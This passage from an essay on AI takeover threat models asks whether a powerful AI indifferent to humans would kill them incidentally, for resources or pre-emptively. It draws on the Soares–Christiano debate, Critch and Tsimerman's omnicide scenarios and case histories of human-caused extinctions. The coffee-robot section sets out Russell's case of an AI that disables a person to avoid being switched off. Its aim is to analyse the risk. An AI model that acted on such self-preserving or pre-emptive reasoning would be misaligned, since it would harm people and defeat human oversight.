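The rule also assumes that the agent either spares B or does not. Many harms vary by degree, and slight concern then leads to only slight restraint. If the dam engineer valued each nest at 0.01 units, the best height for his first dam would drop from 40 metres to 39.985, a difference of 1.5 centimetres that probably wouldn't save a single nest. Saving all 120 by not building would mean giving up 1,600 units, so he would have to value each nest at more than 13 units. The ants' prospects depend on how much he would have to give up to avoid harming them altogether, for example by moving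 the nests.

### Soares and Christiano on the price of sparing people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an indifferent AI could kill people without going out of its way to do so. If it enclosed the Sun for its own purposes, everything on Earth would freeze. He expects such an AI to burn the living world for fuel as well as harvesting the Sun. Soares was answering people who hope that an indifferent AI would have no particular reason to kill anybody. In the comments, he and Christiano disagreed about whether an AI would make the sacrifices needed to leave people alive.

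Christiano thought that Soares should have discussed quantities. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that developed its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a great many people, and he considers pollution from such rapid growth a much more plausible danger than a shell around the Sun. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month. If the AI has ten billion years ahead of it, a month is one part in 120 billion of that time, which falls within his range. He considers the energy in living things negligible compared with the delay.

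We can put his figures into the decision rule by measuring everything as a share of the AI's total resources. His range for *c* is then a trillionth to a billionth. If the AI would give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive, *w* × *H* is between a thousand and a million times larger than *c*, and people live. If *w* is zero, people die anywhere in that range.

Soares did not contest the estimate in his reply. He later explained that his post was only about an AI that is *utterly* indifferent to people, and he added a sentence at the top saying so. Christiano accepts that an AI that doesn't care at all might kill people for resources, though he thinks other causes of death are likelier, above all war between AIs. They largely agree about what indifference would lead to, so the remaining question is whether an AI would care about people at all.

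Christiano thinks it would be surprising if an AI didn't care even a little about the civilisation that made it. A trillionth of humanity's yearly resources is about $100, and most societies would spend far more on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. He suspects most minds have messy preferences, and that an AI could end up caring a little in many ways. He says he knows of no concrete example of an intelligent system that would robustly not care.

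Soares had already said in his post that making an AI care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it want what its designers intend. In his reply to Christiano, he called it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something rather like humans, but he doesn't expect this to save anyone. Humans trying to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and an AI slightly fond of people might likewise replace them with something it liked better. In the post, he also points out that horse numbers collapsed after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. People would be safe only if the AI preferred them to anything else it could make from the same matter.

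This is a good objection to easy optimism about small weights. The *w* in the rule has to apply to people as they are and to what they would count as harm. A preference for something similar to people could leave *w* at zero, or even increase what the AI gives up by sparing them, because they would occupy matter it could turn into the version it prefers. Christiano's messy preferences could also include dislike. He says that tiny preferences in either direction would outweigh the small gain in resources, so an AI with a slightly negative *w* might kill people even at some loss to itself, which would be spite rather than incidental harm.

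Neither man had much evidence about how much weight an AI would give to people. One commenter asked Soares whether language models that seem to care about humans counted against his view. Soares answered that predicting how a caring person sounds is not much evidence of caring. The commenter replied that further training had made the models favour some kinds of text over others, so they no longer merely predicted. The analogy with humans is also weak. People do spend money on creatures they have no use for, but extinctions show that this concern often came too late or covered too few creatures.

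The dispute is partly about whether everyone would die, but many people could die even if some survived. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals would kill a large fraction of people but probably not all of them. The author calls the piece low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and doesn't think moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what anybody does.

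### An extinction that nobody intends

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine how a whole economy could harm people in this way. They first divide possible omnicides (killings of all or almost all humans) involving AI by whether the killing is intended. They then divide the intended ones by whether the intention belongs to states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They present their stories as avoidable possibilities and give no probabilities.

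The unintentional story begins with language models that handle business correspondence better than people do. Household robots become common, and many owners see them as friends. Some countries grant robots legal rights and later allow them to hold political office. By 2030 robots have joined the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers of almost everything. Humans are now a small minority of customers and voters. In region after region, farmland earns more when covered with solar panels than when used to grow food. Pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines builds up in some places. Within a few years most people have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy.

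Most of the deaths in this story are not incidental harm as defined here. People lose their farmland because the machines have a use for it, which is resource competition. The pollution is incidental, since the machines gain nothing from poisoning anyone. When some humans protest violently, the machines deliberately kill them as pests. Critch and Tsimerman can still call the whole event unintentional because their scheme depends on intention rather than on what the killer gains, and nobody in the story has the goal of killing humans. This mixture is also more realistic than a pure case. For example, the operator of a single solar farm can take one family's field, poison another family's well and call in guards against a third.

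The story also shows a limit to Christiano's arithmetic. Farmland, counting pasture, covers more than a third of the world's land. For an economy still confined to the Earth, leaving all of it to people would use far more than a billionth of its resources. His figure makes sense for an AI that can expect to spread through space and only has to accept a short delay. Before that, sparing people could take enough resources to outweigh a slight concern for them. In the story, the moral argument for preserving humans still exists, but it has little political influence.

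### A larger footprint and a smaller relative cost

A wider capability gap affects incidental harm in two ways. The stronger agent's projects disturb more things, including things the agent has no use for. Sparing the weaker party would also take a smaller share of the agent's resources.

Waste heat is a good example of a growing footprint, because the machine that gives it off has no use for it. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, so the extra warmth hardly matters. If machines on the ground used 600 times as much energy as people do now, from fusion or from sunlight collected elsewhere and sent down, their heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet would have to become about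 2.4% warmer, measured from absolute zero, to radiate the extra heat. That is roughly 6°C, before counting any further effects on the climate. This could happen even if the machines wanted nothing that people have and each one was harmless on its own.

As an agent grows richer, sparing people may take a smaller share of its resources, but whether this makes them safer depends on how the agent values additional resources. Suppose that sparing B always means giving up one unit, and that A values sparing B as much as 0.0001 units. If A values its billionth unit as much as its first, keeping the unit matters ten thousand times as much to A as sparing B, however rich A becomes and however small a share of its resources that unit is.

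Many people value an extra pound less when they already have plenty. Suppose A does too, and the value it places on its total resources, R, is the natural logarithm of R. Giving up one unit then reduces that value by about 1/R. If R is 1,000, the loss is 0.001, and a concern for B worth 0.0001 is too weak to make A give up a unit to spare B. If R is a million, the loss is 0.000001, and the same concern is a hundred times larger than it needs to be. A therefore stops harming B once it has more than about 10,000 units, even though its concern for B hasn't changed.

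Christiano's argument works best for agents of this second kind, or for agents that set aside a fixed share of their resources for purposes they care about only slightly. It works less well for an agent that always wants more just as strongly. The amount an agent loses through a delay also grows with its reach. A month's delay may take only a tiny share of an AI's future, but if that future includes many galaxies, that share could be more than humanity has ever owned. If the AI gives people's interests only a tiny weight, that weight protects them only if the AI judges the loss as a share of its future rather than by its absolute size.

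The no-rivalry argument is weakest for incidental harm, which doesn't depend on rivalry and so doesn't end when the gap between the agents widens. If the stronger agent gives the weaker one no weight at all, a wider gap makes matters worse, because the stronger agent's projects reach further and nothing makes it avoid harming anyone. If it gives the weaker one some weight, of the right kind, a wide enough gap can mean that it has to give up so little to spare the weaker one that it does so. The gap alone can't make it willing to give up anything.

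## What does the record of human-caused extinctions show?

Humans have long been far more capable than other animals, and have driven many species extinct. This history is the closest we have to a test of how weak creatures fare alongside a strong one with different goals. Four cases are especially useful because we know roughly what people wanted when they wiped out the species or nearly did.

### A butterfly on the dunes

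The Xerces blue was a lavender butterfly that lived on the coastal sand dunes of San Francisco, where its caterpillars fed mostly on deerweed. As the city grew, builders covered the dunes until the butterfly had only a few sites left. The entomologist W. Harry Lange collected the last specimens on 23 March 1941, according to *Whole genomes from the extinct Xerces Blue butterfly* by de Dios Martinez, Fontsere and colleagues. Smithsonian magazine's *This Butterfly Is the First U.S. Insect to Be Wiped Out* also cites decades of livestock grazing, which stripped the dunes of plants, as a cause.

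The harm to the butterfly was incidental, like the harm to Hawking's ants. Nobody was trying to get rid of the butterfly. It ate nothing that people wanted, and its presence on a plot made no difference to the price a builder got for a house there.

The Xerces blue may already have been vulnerable. De Dios Martinez and colleagues sequenced the genomes of four museum specimens and found 22% less genetic variation on average than in silvery blues, its closest living relative, from the same period. Its population also seems to have been shrinking since about 75,000 years ago. They conclude that the destruction of its habitat was "likely the final blow". A rare species confined to a small area can die out from a harm that a more common one would survive. But the Xerces blue had survived for all that time, and there is no sign that it would have disappeared in 1941 without the city.

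The Xerces blue butterfly disappeared from the dunes where it lived, but for a long time it wasn't certain that a species had been lost, because it might have been only a local population of another butterfly. The Field Museum's *DNA from 93-year-old butterfly confirms the first US case* (2021) reports that researchers found the DNA of an old specimen distinct enough for the Xerces blue to count as a species. Its loss therefore belongs in the list of extinctions, which doesn't include local populations.

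### Two animals accused of theft

The thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, was a striped marsupial about the size of a dog. The National Museum of Australia's *Extinction of thylacine* puts the population at about 5,000 when Europeans settled in Tasmania in the early 1800s. The settlers brought sheep, and many believed thylacines were killing the flocks. The Van Diemen's Land Company, which held large pastures in the north-west, offered bounties on thylacines in 1830 and 1839, according to the University of Tasmania's *The Real Thylacine?*. From 1888 to 1909 the Tasmanian government paid £1 for each dead adult and ten shillings for each young animal.

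Times Higher Education reports 2,207 claimed thylacine killings under the government scheme. At the scheme's height, the government paid a bounty about every two days, but in 1909 it paid only one. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. The University of Tasmania's *Natural Phenomenon* notes that the government had given the species full protection only 59 days earlier.

Feral dogs and bad management caused most of the sheep losses that farmers blamed on the thylacine, so it competed with them for the flock much less than they believed. The thylacine's build also counts against the accusation. *Functional ecological convergence between the thylacine and small prey-focused canids* compares its skull shape with that of other predators and groups it with those that usually take prey weighing less than 45% of their own body weight. An average thylacine weighed about 16.7 kilograms, so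 its usual prey would have weighed less than 7.5 kilograms. It could have killed a young lamb, but a grown sheep would have been unusual prey.

The removal test gives different results here for the farmers' beliefs and for their finances. They killed the thylacine because they thought they would be much better off without it, but its absence made little difference to them. Robert Paddle, a historian of the thylacine, argues that it was a scapegoat for losses with other causes, including drought and mismanagement. Managers who had put sheep on unsuitable land presumably preferred to blame a wild animal, so part of the thylacine's bad reputation may have come from disputes between people.

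Fur trappers had a better-founded complaint. Paddle, in *The thylacine's last straw*, mentions that they killed thylacines for eating the possums and wallabies caught in their snares, which is real competition. He also examines the possible role of an epidemic disease in the final decline. However, a computer model that combines the bounties with the loss of the thylacine's wild prey to hunters and sheep can reproduce the population's collapse after 1905 without disease. Those hunters wanted kangaroos and wallabies, so to that extent the thylacine also lost out in competition for food.

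China's campaign against sparrows began with a similar complaint and went much faster. In 1955, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and he put the birds on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. From 1958, people smashed nests and eggs, shot sparrows with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let people drive out its sparrows, a crowd surrounded the building and drummed for two days. The staff then needed shovels to clear away the dead birds. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, put the number killed at about two billion sparrows in two years.

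Chinese biologists had warned against Mao's campaign to kill sparrows. Adult sparrows eat grain, but in spring and summer they also eat insects, which make up as much as 70–80% of fledglings' diet. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed out that Frederick the Great had tried to rid Prussia of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of insects and had to import more birds. Mao went ahead anyway. In 1960, after insects had spread widely, he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. The government reportedly brought in 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though formal confirmation is difficult to find.

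Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so Frank and colleagues used modern sightings and data on soil and climate to estimate how well each county suited sparrows. They then tracked harvests in 610 rural counties, using figures from local archives because officials at the time had exaggerated their own. Before 1958, rice and wheat harvests in the counties that suited sparrows did not fall relative to those in other counties. Afterwards, a county one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3% of its rice and 8.7% of its wheat. The output of sweet potatoes, which locusts damage less because they grow underground, rose more in the counties that suited sparrows.

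These losses came during the famine of 1959–61, the deadliest on record. Frank and colleagues estimate that the sparrow campaign caused about a fifth of the crop losses in those years and nearly two million deaths, or 6.5% of the famine's total. The government worsened the famine by demanding more grain from the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because it expected their harvests to improve.

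The harvest estimate is more reliable than the one for deaths. Frank and colleagues have no county records of insect outbreaks, so they infer the outbreaks from their other evidence. The extra deaths are clear in 1960, but with their continuous measure of suitability, the effect over 1958–61 as a whole is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their national totals also assume that damage rises linearly with suitability.

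Even with a much smaller death toll, the sparrow would be an odd rival. People killed sparrows as competitors for grain because they had noticed only what the birds ate, but sparrows seem to have saved more grain than they ate. The Chinese government in effect carried out the removal test on a whole country, and the country was worse off without sparrows.

### The Rocky Mountain locust

The Rocky Mountain locust really did destroy farmers' crops. In 1875 a swarm took five days to pass over Plattsmouth, Nebraska. A. L. Child of the US Signal Corps timed it, telegraphed the surrounding towns and estimated that it was 1,800 miles long and at least 110 miles wide. Before the end of the year, soldiers were handing out food and blankets to ruined farming families. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, who tells the story in High Country News, puts the swarm at about 10 billion insects. That must be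 far too low, because it would mean one locust for every 550 square feet or so over the area Child estimated, and these swarms hid the sun.

Settlers fought the locusts with fire, floods and dynamite. They also dragged pans of tar across their fields to catch the young ones before they could fly. According to Lockwood, none of this made much difference. Yet the species was gone within three decades, and the last specimen collected alive came from the Canadian prairie in 1902.

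In 1990, Lockwood and Larry DeBrey proposed an explanation for the locust's extinction. Its swarms covered much of the continent, but between outbreaks the species shrank back to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana. Settlers found that these valleys were the best places to farm. They ploughed the ground, diverted streams for irrigation, let cattle and sheep graze the banks and removed the beavers. This destroyed the refuges that every new swarm had to come from. Lockwood says the idea came to him while he was teaching students about the monarch butterfly, which spreads across North America each summer but winters in a few pockets of Mexican forest, where a logging crew could wipe it out within weeks.

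The evidence for this is circumstantial. Lockwood's team spent years searching glaciers for frozen locusts and recovered 130 largely intact bodies from one in Wyoming, which they date to the early 1600s. The layers of ice show that the species had swarmed and collapsed for centuries before the settlers came, so the last collapse was unusual only in that the numbers never recovered. Lockwood admits that the ice revealed frustratingly little about why. His case depends on farming having reached the right valleys at the right time, and on the weakness of other explanations, such as the disappearance of the bison or a change in climate. He says his theory has become the most widely accepted one.

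If he is right, the locust was a rival of the farmers, but that was not why it died out. It meets the removal test for a rival, since the farmers would plainly have been better off without it. To tell whether they destroyed it *as* a rival, we have to ask whether they would have done the same to a harmless insect. They would have, because they ploughed the valleys to grow crops, and a farmer who had never heard of locusts would have ploughed the same fields.

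The settlers' government would have been glad to exterminate the locust deliberately. In *The Rocky Mountain Locust* (1880), an official report, Riley described "how best to destroy the insect in its native or permanent breeding-grounds" as an important unsolved problem. Farmers also knew that ploughing destroyed locust eggs. If the government had sent ploughs into the valleys for that reason, the extinction would have resulted from resource competition rather than incidental harm. An observer who saw only the ploughing and the dead locusts could not tell which had happened.

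Smithsonian magazine calls the Xerces blue the first US insect that humans drove to extinction. According to Lockwood, humans drove the locust to extinction about forty years earlier. That extinction may be easier to overlook because the people responsible did not know they had caused it.

### Is building on a habitat competition for land?

The Xerces blue butterfly and the builders both needed the dunes, and the same patch of sand can't hold both a street and a stand of deerweed. It seems natural to say that they competed for land, or that the builders didn't notice the butterfly. Which description is correct depends on whether the butterfly's presence hindered the builders in any way.

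Suppose an empty plot is worth 100 to a builder. If butterflies live on it, the plot is still worth 100, because he can build the same house without dealing with them. Removing them would not change the plot's value to him, so by the removal test the harm to them is incidental. Now suppose the plot has burrowing animals that will undermine the foundations unless he spends 5 to remove them. The plot is then worth only 95 to him. He and the animals are competing for the ground, and he has a reason, worth up to 5, to want them gone.

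Resource competition and incidental harm can occur in the same valley. Settlers in Montana got rid of beavers because beaver dams interfered with farming, so beavers and settlers were competing for the valley floor. Between outbreaks, the few locusts in the grass there did farmers almost no harm, and the settlers destroyed the locusts' habitat incidentally.

Although the butterfly and the builder both need the dune, their relation is a one-sided interaction rather than competition, because the builder's street kept the butterfly out and the butterfly never stopped a street from being built. In the competition equations, this is the case where the weak species has no effect on the strong one. As the weak species' effect shrinks towards zero, competition gradually becomes incidental harm.

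A wider capability gap can therefore turn a competitor into an incidental victim. A better-equipped builder might sink his foundations below the burrows and forget about the animals. They would no longer compete with him, but building a house on top of them could still harm them.

People can also make an animal a rival to others by trying to protect it. A law that forbids building where a rare butterfly lives makes the butterfly expensive to the landowner, who may then wish it gone.

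The four animals compare as follows:

| | Did its presence cost people anything? | Would people have done the same to an animal they thought harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Xerces blue | No | Yes |
| Thylacine | A little, but much less than farmers believed | Mostly not |
| Sparrow | Some grain, though it apparently saved more | No |
| Rocky Mountain locust | A great deal | Yes, if Lockwood is right |

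The left-hand column doesn't predict what happened to each animal, as it should if the no-rivalry argument is right that rivals are in danger and other animals are safe. The butterfly died out although it did people no harm. The locust did them a great deal of harm, but it seems to have died out for some other reason. People made the greatest deliberate effort against the sparrow, yet it was the only one of the four to recover. It survived largely because it also lived outside China, while the locust had no refuge elsewhere.

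### What threatens most species

Four cases are too few to show how common each route is. In *The ravages of guns, nets and bulldozers*, Maxwell, Fuller and colleagues (2016) counted the threats to 8,688 species that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) listed as threatened or near threatened. Overexploitation, which means taking plants or animals from the wild faster than they can recover, affected 72% of them. Farming affected 62%, urban development 35% and climate change 19%. The percentages total more than 100 because most of these species face several threats.

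Counting threats doesn't show how much damage each one does. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) instead combined studies that had compared the effects of different causes. They found that changes in land and sea use had done the most harm worldwide, followed by direct exploitation and then pollution. In the oceans, direct exploitation had done the most harm.

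These figures do not show how much of the harm is competition and how much is incidental. Their categories describe what people were doing, while the three routes depend on what people gained from the victim's loss. For example, a farmer who poisons the birds that eat his seed is competing with them, while one who drains a marsh full of harmless frogs harms them incidentally, but both appear under agriculture.

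Overexploitation is just as mixed. A fisherman who catches tuna wants the tuna, which is a reason for harm that none of the three routes quite describes. If his net also drowns a turtle, the harm is incidental, because he gains nothing from it. Maxwell and colleagues also count logging as overexploitation, and it affects more than 4,000 of the species in their analysis. Loggers want the trees, and most of the birds, shrews and monkeys that live in them are harmed incidentally, as the Xerces blue was.

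For hunting, the IUCN comes closer to recording motives. Its list of threats separates animals that people hunt for use, animals that die when the hunter was after something else, and animals that people persecute or control as pests. The thylacine would belong with the pests. The list has no similar division for farming or building, so nobody can work out each route's share from the published totals.

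It is fairly clear that the harm from pollution and climate change is almost entirely incidental, since the people responsible gain nothing from the damage to wildlife. Much of the harm from farming and building must be incidental too, because most of the species that lose their homes never caused anyone a financial loss. Status rivalry hardly appears in the record. People have killed lions to impress one another, but very few have competed with the animals themselves for status.

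### Most species are still here

These lists include only species in trouble, and most species are not known to be in trouble. The IUCN has recorded roughly 900 extinctions since 1500, a very small fraction of the two million or so species that biologists have named. Many more species must have died out before anybody described them.

A defender of the no-rivalry argument can point out that species with different aims live alongside one another all the time, usually in one of three arrangements. Some help each other, as people and honeybees do. Others keep apart, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do. In by far the most common arrangement, the stronger species ignores the weaker, as people ignore most of what lives in the sea. People could wipe out many of these creatures if they tried, but they have other priorities. If unequal creatures usually get along this way, the defender says, we should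 expect the same of humans and a superintelligent AI unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise.

On this view, greater capability is not such a reason, because it makes peaceful options easier as well as violent ones. An AI that could easily destroy people could also easily avoid them, find its energy elsewhere or bargain with them. Humans have never traded with ants, partly because we can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to us. Fighting is also risky, since even a very weak party may hit back when desperate.

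The point about effort is correct within limits. Suppose a farmer could destroy every wasps' nest in the district in 20 days or fence them off in 10. He builds the fences. If better tools make him ten times faster at both jobs, his greater power doesn't change his choice, because fencing takes 1 day and destroying the nests takes 2.

The San Francisco builders could avoid harming the butterfly or carry on as they were, and carrying on took no extra effort. Similarly, if the farmer's wasps never sting anyone and he only wants to plough the field, he can spend 10 days building a fence or not build one. Even if better tools cut the work to 1 day, he won't build the fence unless he cares about wasps at least a little. Easier avoidance protects a creature that would otherwise be worth fighting, but it does much less for one that the stronger party can simply ignore. The wider the gap in power,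 the more creatures the stronger party can ignore.

Being useful to the stronger party is not a reliable protection either. The sparrows were useful to Chinese farmers, and biologists had said so, but people still killed about two billion of them. A more capable agent would probably have known not to kill them, but it would also be better at finding substitutes. Honeybees, for example, would be less secure if somebody invented a cheaper way to pollinate an orchard.

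### What the survivors have in common

The survival of most species is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a species can survive while many of its members are killed. Ants can thrive as a group while people destroy anthills every day, and the sparrow survived despite the two billion deaths. If an AI's projects killed nine people in ten and left the rest alone, humanity would also count as a surviving species.

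There are still lots of frogs, as Schmidhuber says, but about two in five amphibian species are threatened with extinction, a higher share than for mammals or birds. Besides the loss of their ponds and forests, many suffer from a skin fungus that the trade in live animals has helped to spread, though hardly any of the people involved were hostile to frogs.

The share of threatened species also varies widely with how closely a group's needs overlap with ours. By October 2025, the IUCN had assessed about 172,600 species and listed about 48,600 of them, or 28%, as threatened. Biologists did not choose these species at random, so the figure isn't an estimate for all life. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) tried to allow for this in its 2019 assessment and estimated that around a million of perhaps eight million species, or about one in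 eight, are at risk. It had to guess the figure for insects, which make up most of the total.

Large animals have fared much worse than small ones. Most land mammal species that weighed over a tonne 50,000 years ago have died out, many not long after people reached their part of the world, though biologists still argue about how much of this was due to the climate. A large animal gives a hunter more meat, breeds slowly and needs a lot of room. A single tiger may need a territory of many square miles, so a new road or plantation that would hardly affect beetles can leave too little forest for a family of tigers.

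Farming can also help some species at the expense of others. *The Effect of Agricultural Development on the Grasshopper Populations* (2012) describes the Red River Valley of Manitoba, which the Rocky Mountain locust had invaded from time to time for over a century. Farmers drained the valley between 1899 and 1907 and planted grain. The locust disappeared, but grasshoppers as a group lost very little, because two other species that had not been pests before about 1900 became abundant there.

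Today's survivors also can't be treated as a settled result. Many of them live in places that people have only recently been able to reach, such as the deep sea. They have been safe because people were too weak to disturb them, which is the opposite of what the no-rivalry argument says. The human population has since grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion, with far more powerful machines. Some of the remaining species are also dying out slowly, like the weak population in the competition equations, but a count taken today still includes them as survivors.

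Finally, the thousands of species in the record all lived alongside the same strong agent, humans. We can therefore learn from the record how humans treat weaker species, but not how strong agents behave in general. Humans depend on other living things for food and air, and many people care about animals. Another strong agent might treat weaker ones better or much worse, and we can't tell which from the number of species that have survived us.

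### Which animals do people resemble?

Like the vulnerable animals, people are large, have few children, raise them slowly, and use a lot of land and energy per person. They also tend to live on fertile plains, along rivers and near coasts, where anyone building on a large scale would probably want to build too, just as the locust lived in valleys that people wanted to use.

In other ways people are more like rats or crows. They live almost everywhere, so flooding one valley or ruining one city would not come close to wiping them out. They eat almost anything and learn quickly. People can also notice a threat, discuss it and organise against it.

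Lockwood warns against relying on humans' wide range, mobility and large numbers to protect them from extinction. The Rocky Mountain locust had the same advantages, and it ate at least 50 kinds of plants, as well as leather and laundry when it was hungry enough. People, by contrast, get most of their food from corn, wheat and rice, which all belong to one plant family. The locust died out because it depended on a few valleys at one stage of its life, and its numbers elsewhere could not save it once it lost those valleys. Lockwood wonders whether humans might have a similar weak point.

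People don't all depend on a single valley, but they all need breathable air and a climate in which grain will grow. Their wide range protects them well from projects that change one place at a time, because there is always somewhere else to live, but poorly from a project that changes the whole planet, such as one that dims the sunlight or heats the air. People would be about as hard to wipe out as rats for a strong agent working on the scale of a city, but one working on the scale of the Earth could destroy the conditions they need everywhere, which would make them more like the butterflies on the dunes.

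## Do the three routes cover every reason for harm?

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition makes men attack for gain, diffidence for safety, and glory for reputation. "Diffidence" meant distrust in his day, so the second cause is fear of what other people will do.

Hobbes's competition is largely resource competition, and his glory is close to status rivalry, since he describes men fighting over a word, a smile or some other sign that somebody undervalues them. None of the three routes covers fear, his other cause of conflict. Hobbes leaves out incidental harm because he wanted to explain why people fight, and incidental harm can happen without a fight, as it does between the engineer and the ants in Hawking's example.

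Like Schmidhuber, Hobbes starts from near-equality. He says that people of roughly equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, and that two people who want something they cannot both enjoy become enemies. But his standard of equality is very low. He counts the weakest man as equal to the strongest because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others.

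Acting on fear in this way is *pre-emption*, which means harming another now because of what it might do later. A second motive missing from the three routes is *use of the victim*, where the agent uses the victim's body, property or labour. Hobbes includes this under competition, saying that men use violence to make themselves masters of other men's persons, wives, children and cattle. But a man who wants slaves needs other people to exist, unlike a man who wants his neighbour's field and would be better off if the neighbour had never existed.

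| Reason for harm | Hobbes's term | Would A be better off if B had never existed? |
|---|---|---|
| Resource competition | Competition | Yes |
| Status rivalry | Glory | Only if B is ahead |
| Pre-emption | Diffidence | Yes |
| Incidental harm | None | It would make no difference |
| Use of the victim | Part of competition | No, A would be worse off |

Even these five do not cover everything, since people also kill out of revenge or religious hatred. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano suggests that an AI might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might just not like humans very much. Pre-emption and use of the victim matter more here because an agent can have either motive without feeling anything about the victim or caring about its own rank.

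### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell describes a simple case of pre-emption in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy decision problem, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it arrives. The robot can expect 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so it presses the button to gain an expected hundredth of a cup of coffee. Russell argues that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct to do this. It would refrain if it valued the person's life at more than a hundredth of a cup, but its reward does not include the person.

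An agent that harms another to protect itself can easily look spiteful. If A is indifferent to how B fares, it normally won't give up 1 unit to destroy 4 of B's. But if those 4 units are weapons with an even chance of making A lose 3 units later, A expects to lose 1.5 by leaving them alone, so it gives up 1 unit to destroy them.

LeCun answered that once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no more reason to protect itself, and people could then turn it off. That is true of a single cup, but a robot that has to bring coffee every morning has that reason every day.

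Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author, doubted that pressing the button would be the best solution in practice, because people might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. If pressing the button gives other people a 3% chance of stopping the robot before it delivers the coffee, pressing is worth only 0.97, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. If the robot is all-powerful, Zador said, it has many other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared killing to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not the natural answer.

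Russell replied that he had only said what was best in the problem as he had defined it. He added that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid. Zador is right that we can't learn from such a small problem how often killing would be the best choice. But his force field works only "just as well" as killing, so a robot that gives people no weight has no reason to prefer the force field.

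His point about retaliation also depends on how capable the robot is. Suppose a better robot faces only a 0.1% chance of retaliation. Pressing the button is then worth 0.999, more than the 0.99 for leaving the person alone. But a better robot may also be harder to switch off. If the person's chance of doing so drops to 0.01%, leaving the person alone is worth 0.9999, and the robot has no reason to press the button. A capability gap reduces both the risk of being switched off and the risk of retaliation for killing the person, and the robot's choice depends on which falls further.

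### Does fear need near-equals?

Let q be the chance that B will harm A, L what A would lose if B did, and k what A gives up by removing B first, including the risk of retaliation. A has a selfish reason to pre-empt when

q × L > k

and no cheaper way to protect itself. The rule doesn't mention how powerful B is compared with A. B only has to be able to impose a cost. A hornet is no match for a homeowner, but its sting hurts and a pest controller is only a phone call away, so a nest above the front door doesn't last long.

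LeCun unintentionally gave another example when he argued that even the most intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, because a virus is infinitely less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. He meant this as reassurance, but a machine that people can destroy has a reason to fear them. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that the best-known writers on AI risk have neglected this possibility. They worry that an AI will carry out its task in an unforeseen and disastrous way, whereas he argues that an AI and humanity could each be vulnerable to the other, which could lead to all-out war.

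A superintelligent AI might have little to fear from people's own weapons, but Soares argues that it would still have to consider what they could build. A civilisation that has just produced one superintelligence could produce another, and the second might be a real opponent. The first AI could watch everyone closely enough to prevent this, even as people tried to evade it, or make all its equipment robust against whatever they built, but Soares thinks it would be easier to kill them.

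Christiano doubts that this would matter to a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police for every human would not take many resources compared with keeping the humans alive. Christiano is more worried about weaker AIs, which might find it hard to rule out a threat from people without killing them.

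Soares and Christiano are partly answering different questions. Soares compares guarding people with killing them, and an AI that places no value on people will choose whichever takes fewer resources, even if both take very few. Christiano considers an AI with at least a faint preference for keeping people alive. Such an AI's fear of people is most dangerous while the gap in power is moderate, when people can still do serious damage and the AI cannot easily prevent it.

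### Why the two sides might not make a deal

If fighting destroys resources, two sides that fear each other should prefer to settle. Philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) illustrates this with a pot of resources worth 1. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, so both would do better to split the pot evenly and stay at peace.

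In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states go to war even when both sides would prefer a certain deal. One reason is that they may have private information about their strength and an incentive to bluff. Another is a *commitment problem*, in which at least one side would later have a reason to break the deal. This can happen even if they know each other's strength and motives perfectly.

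Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. In many games, people learn to cooperate because they can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't punish the other.

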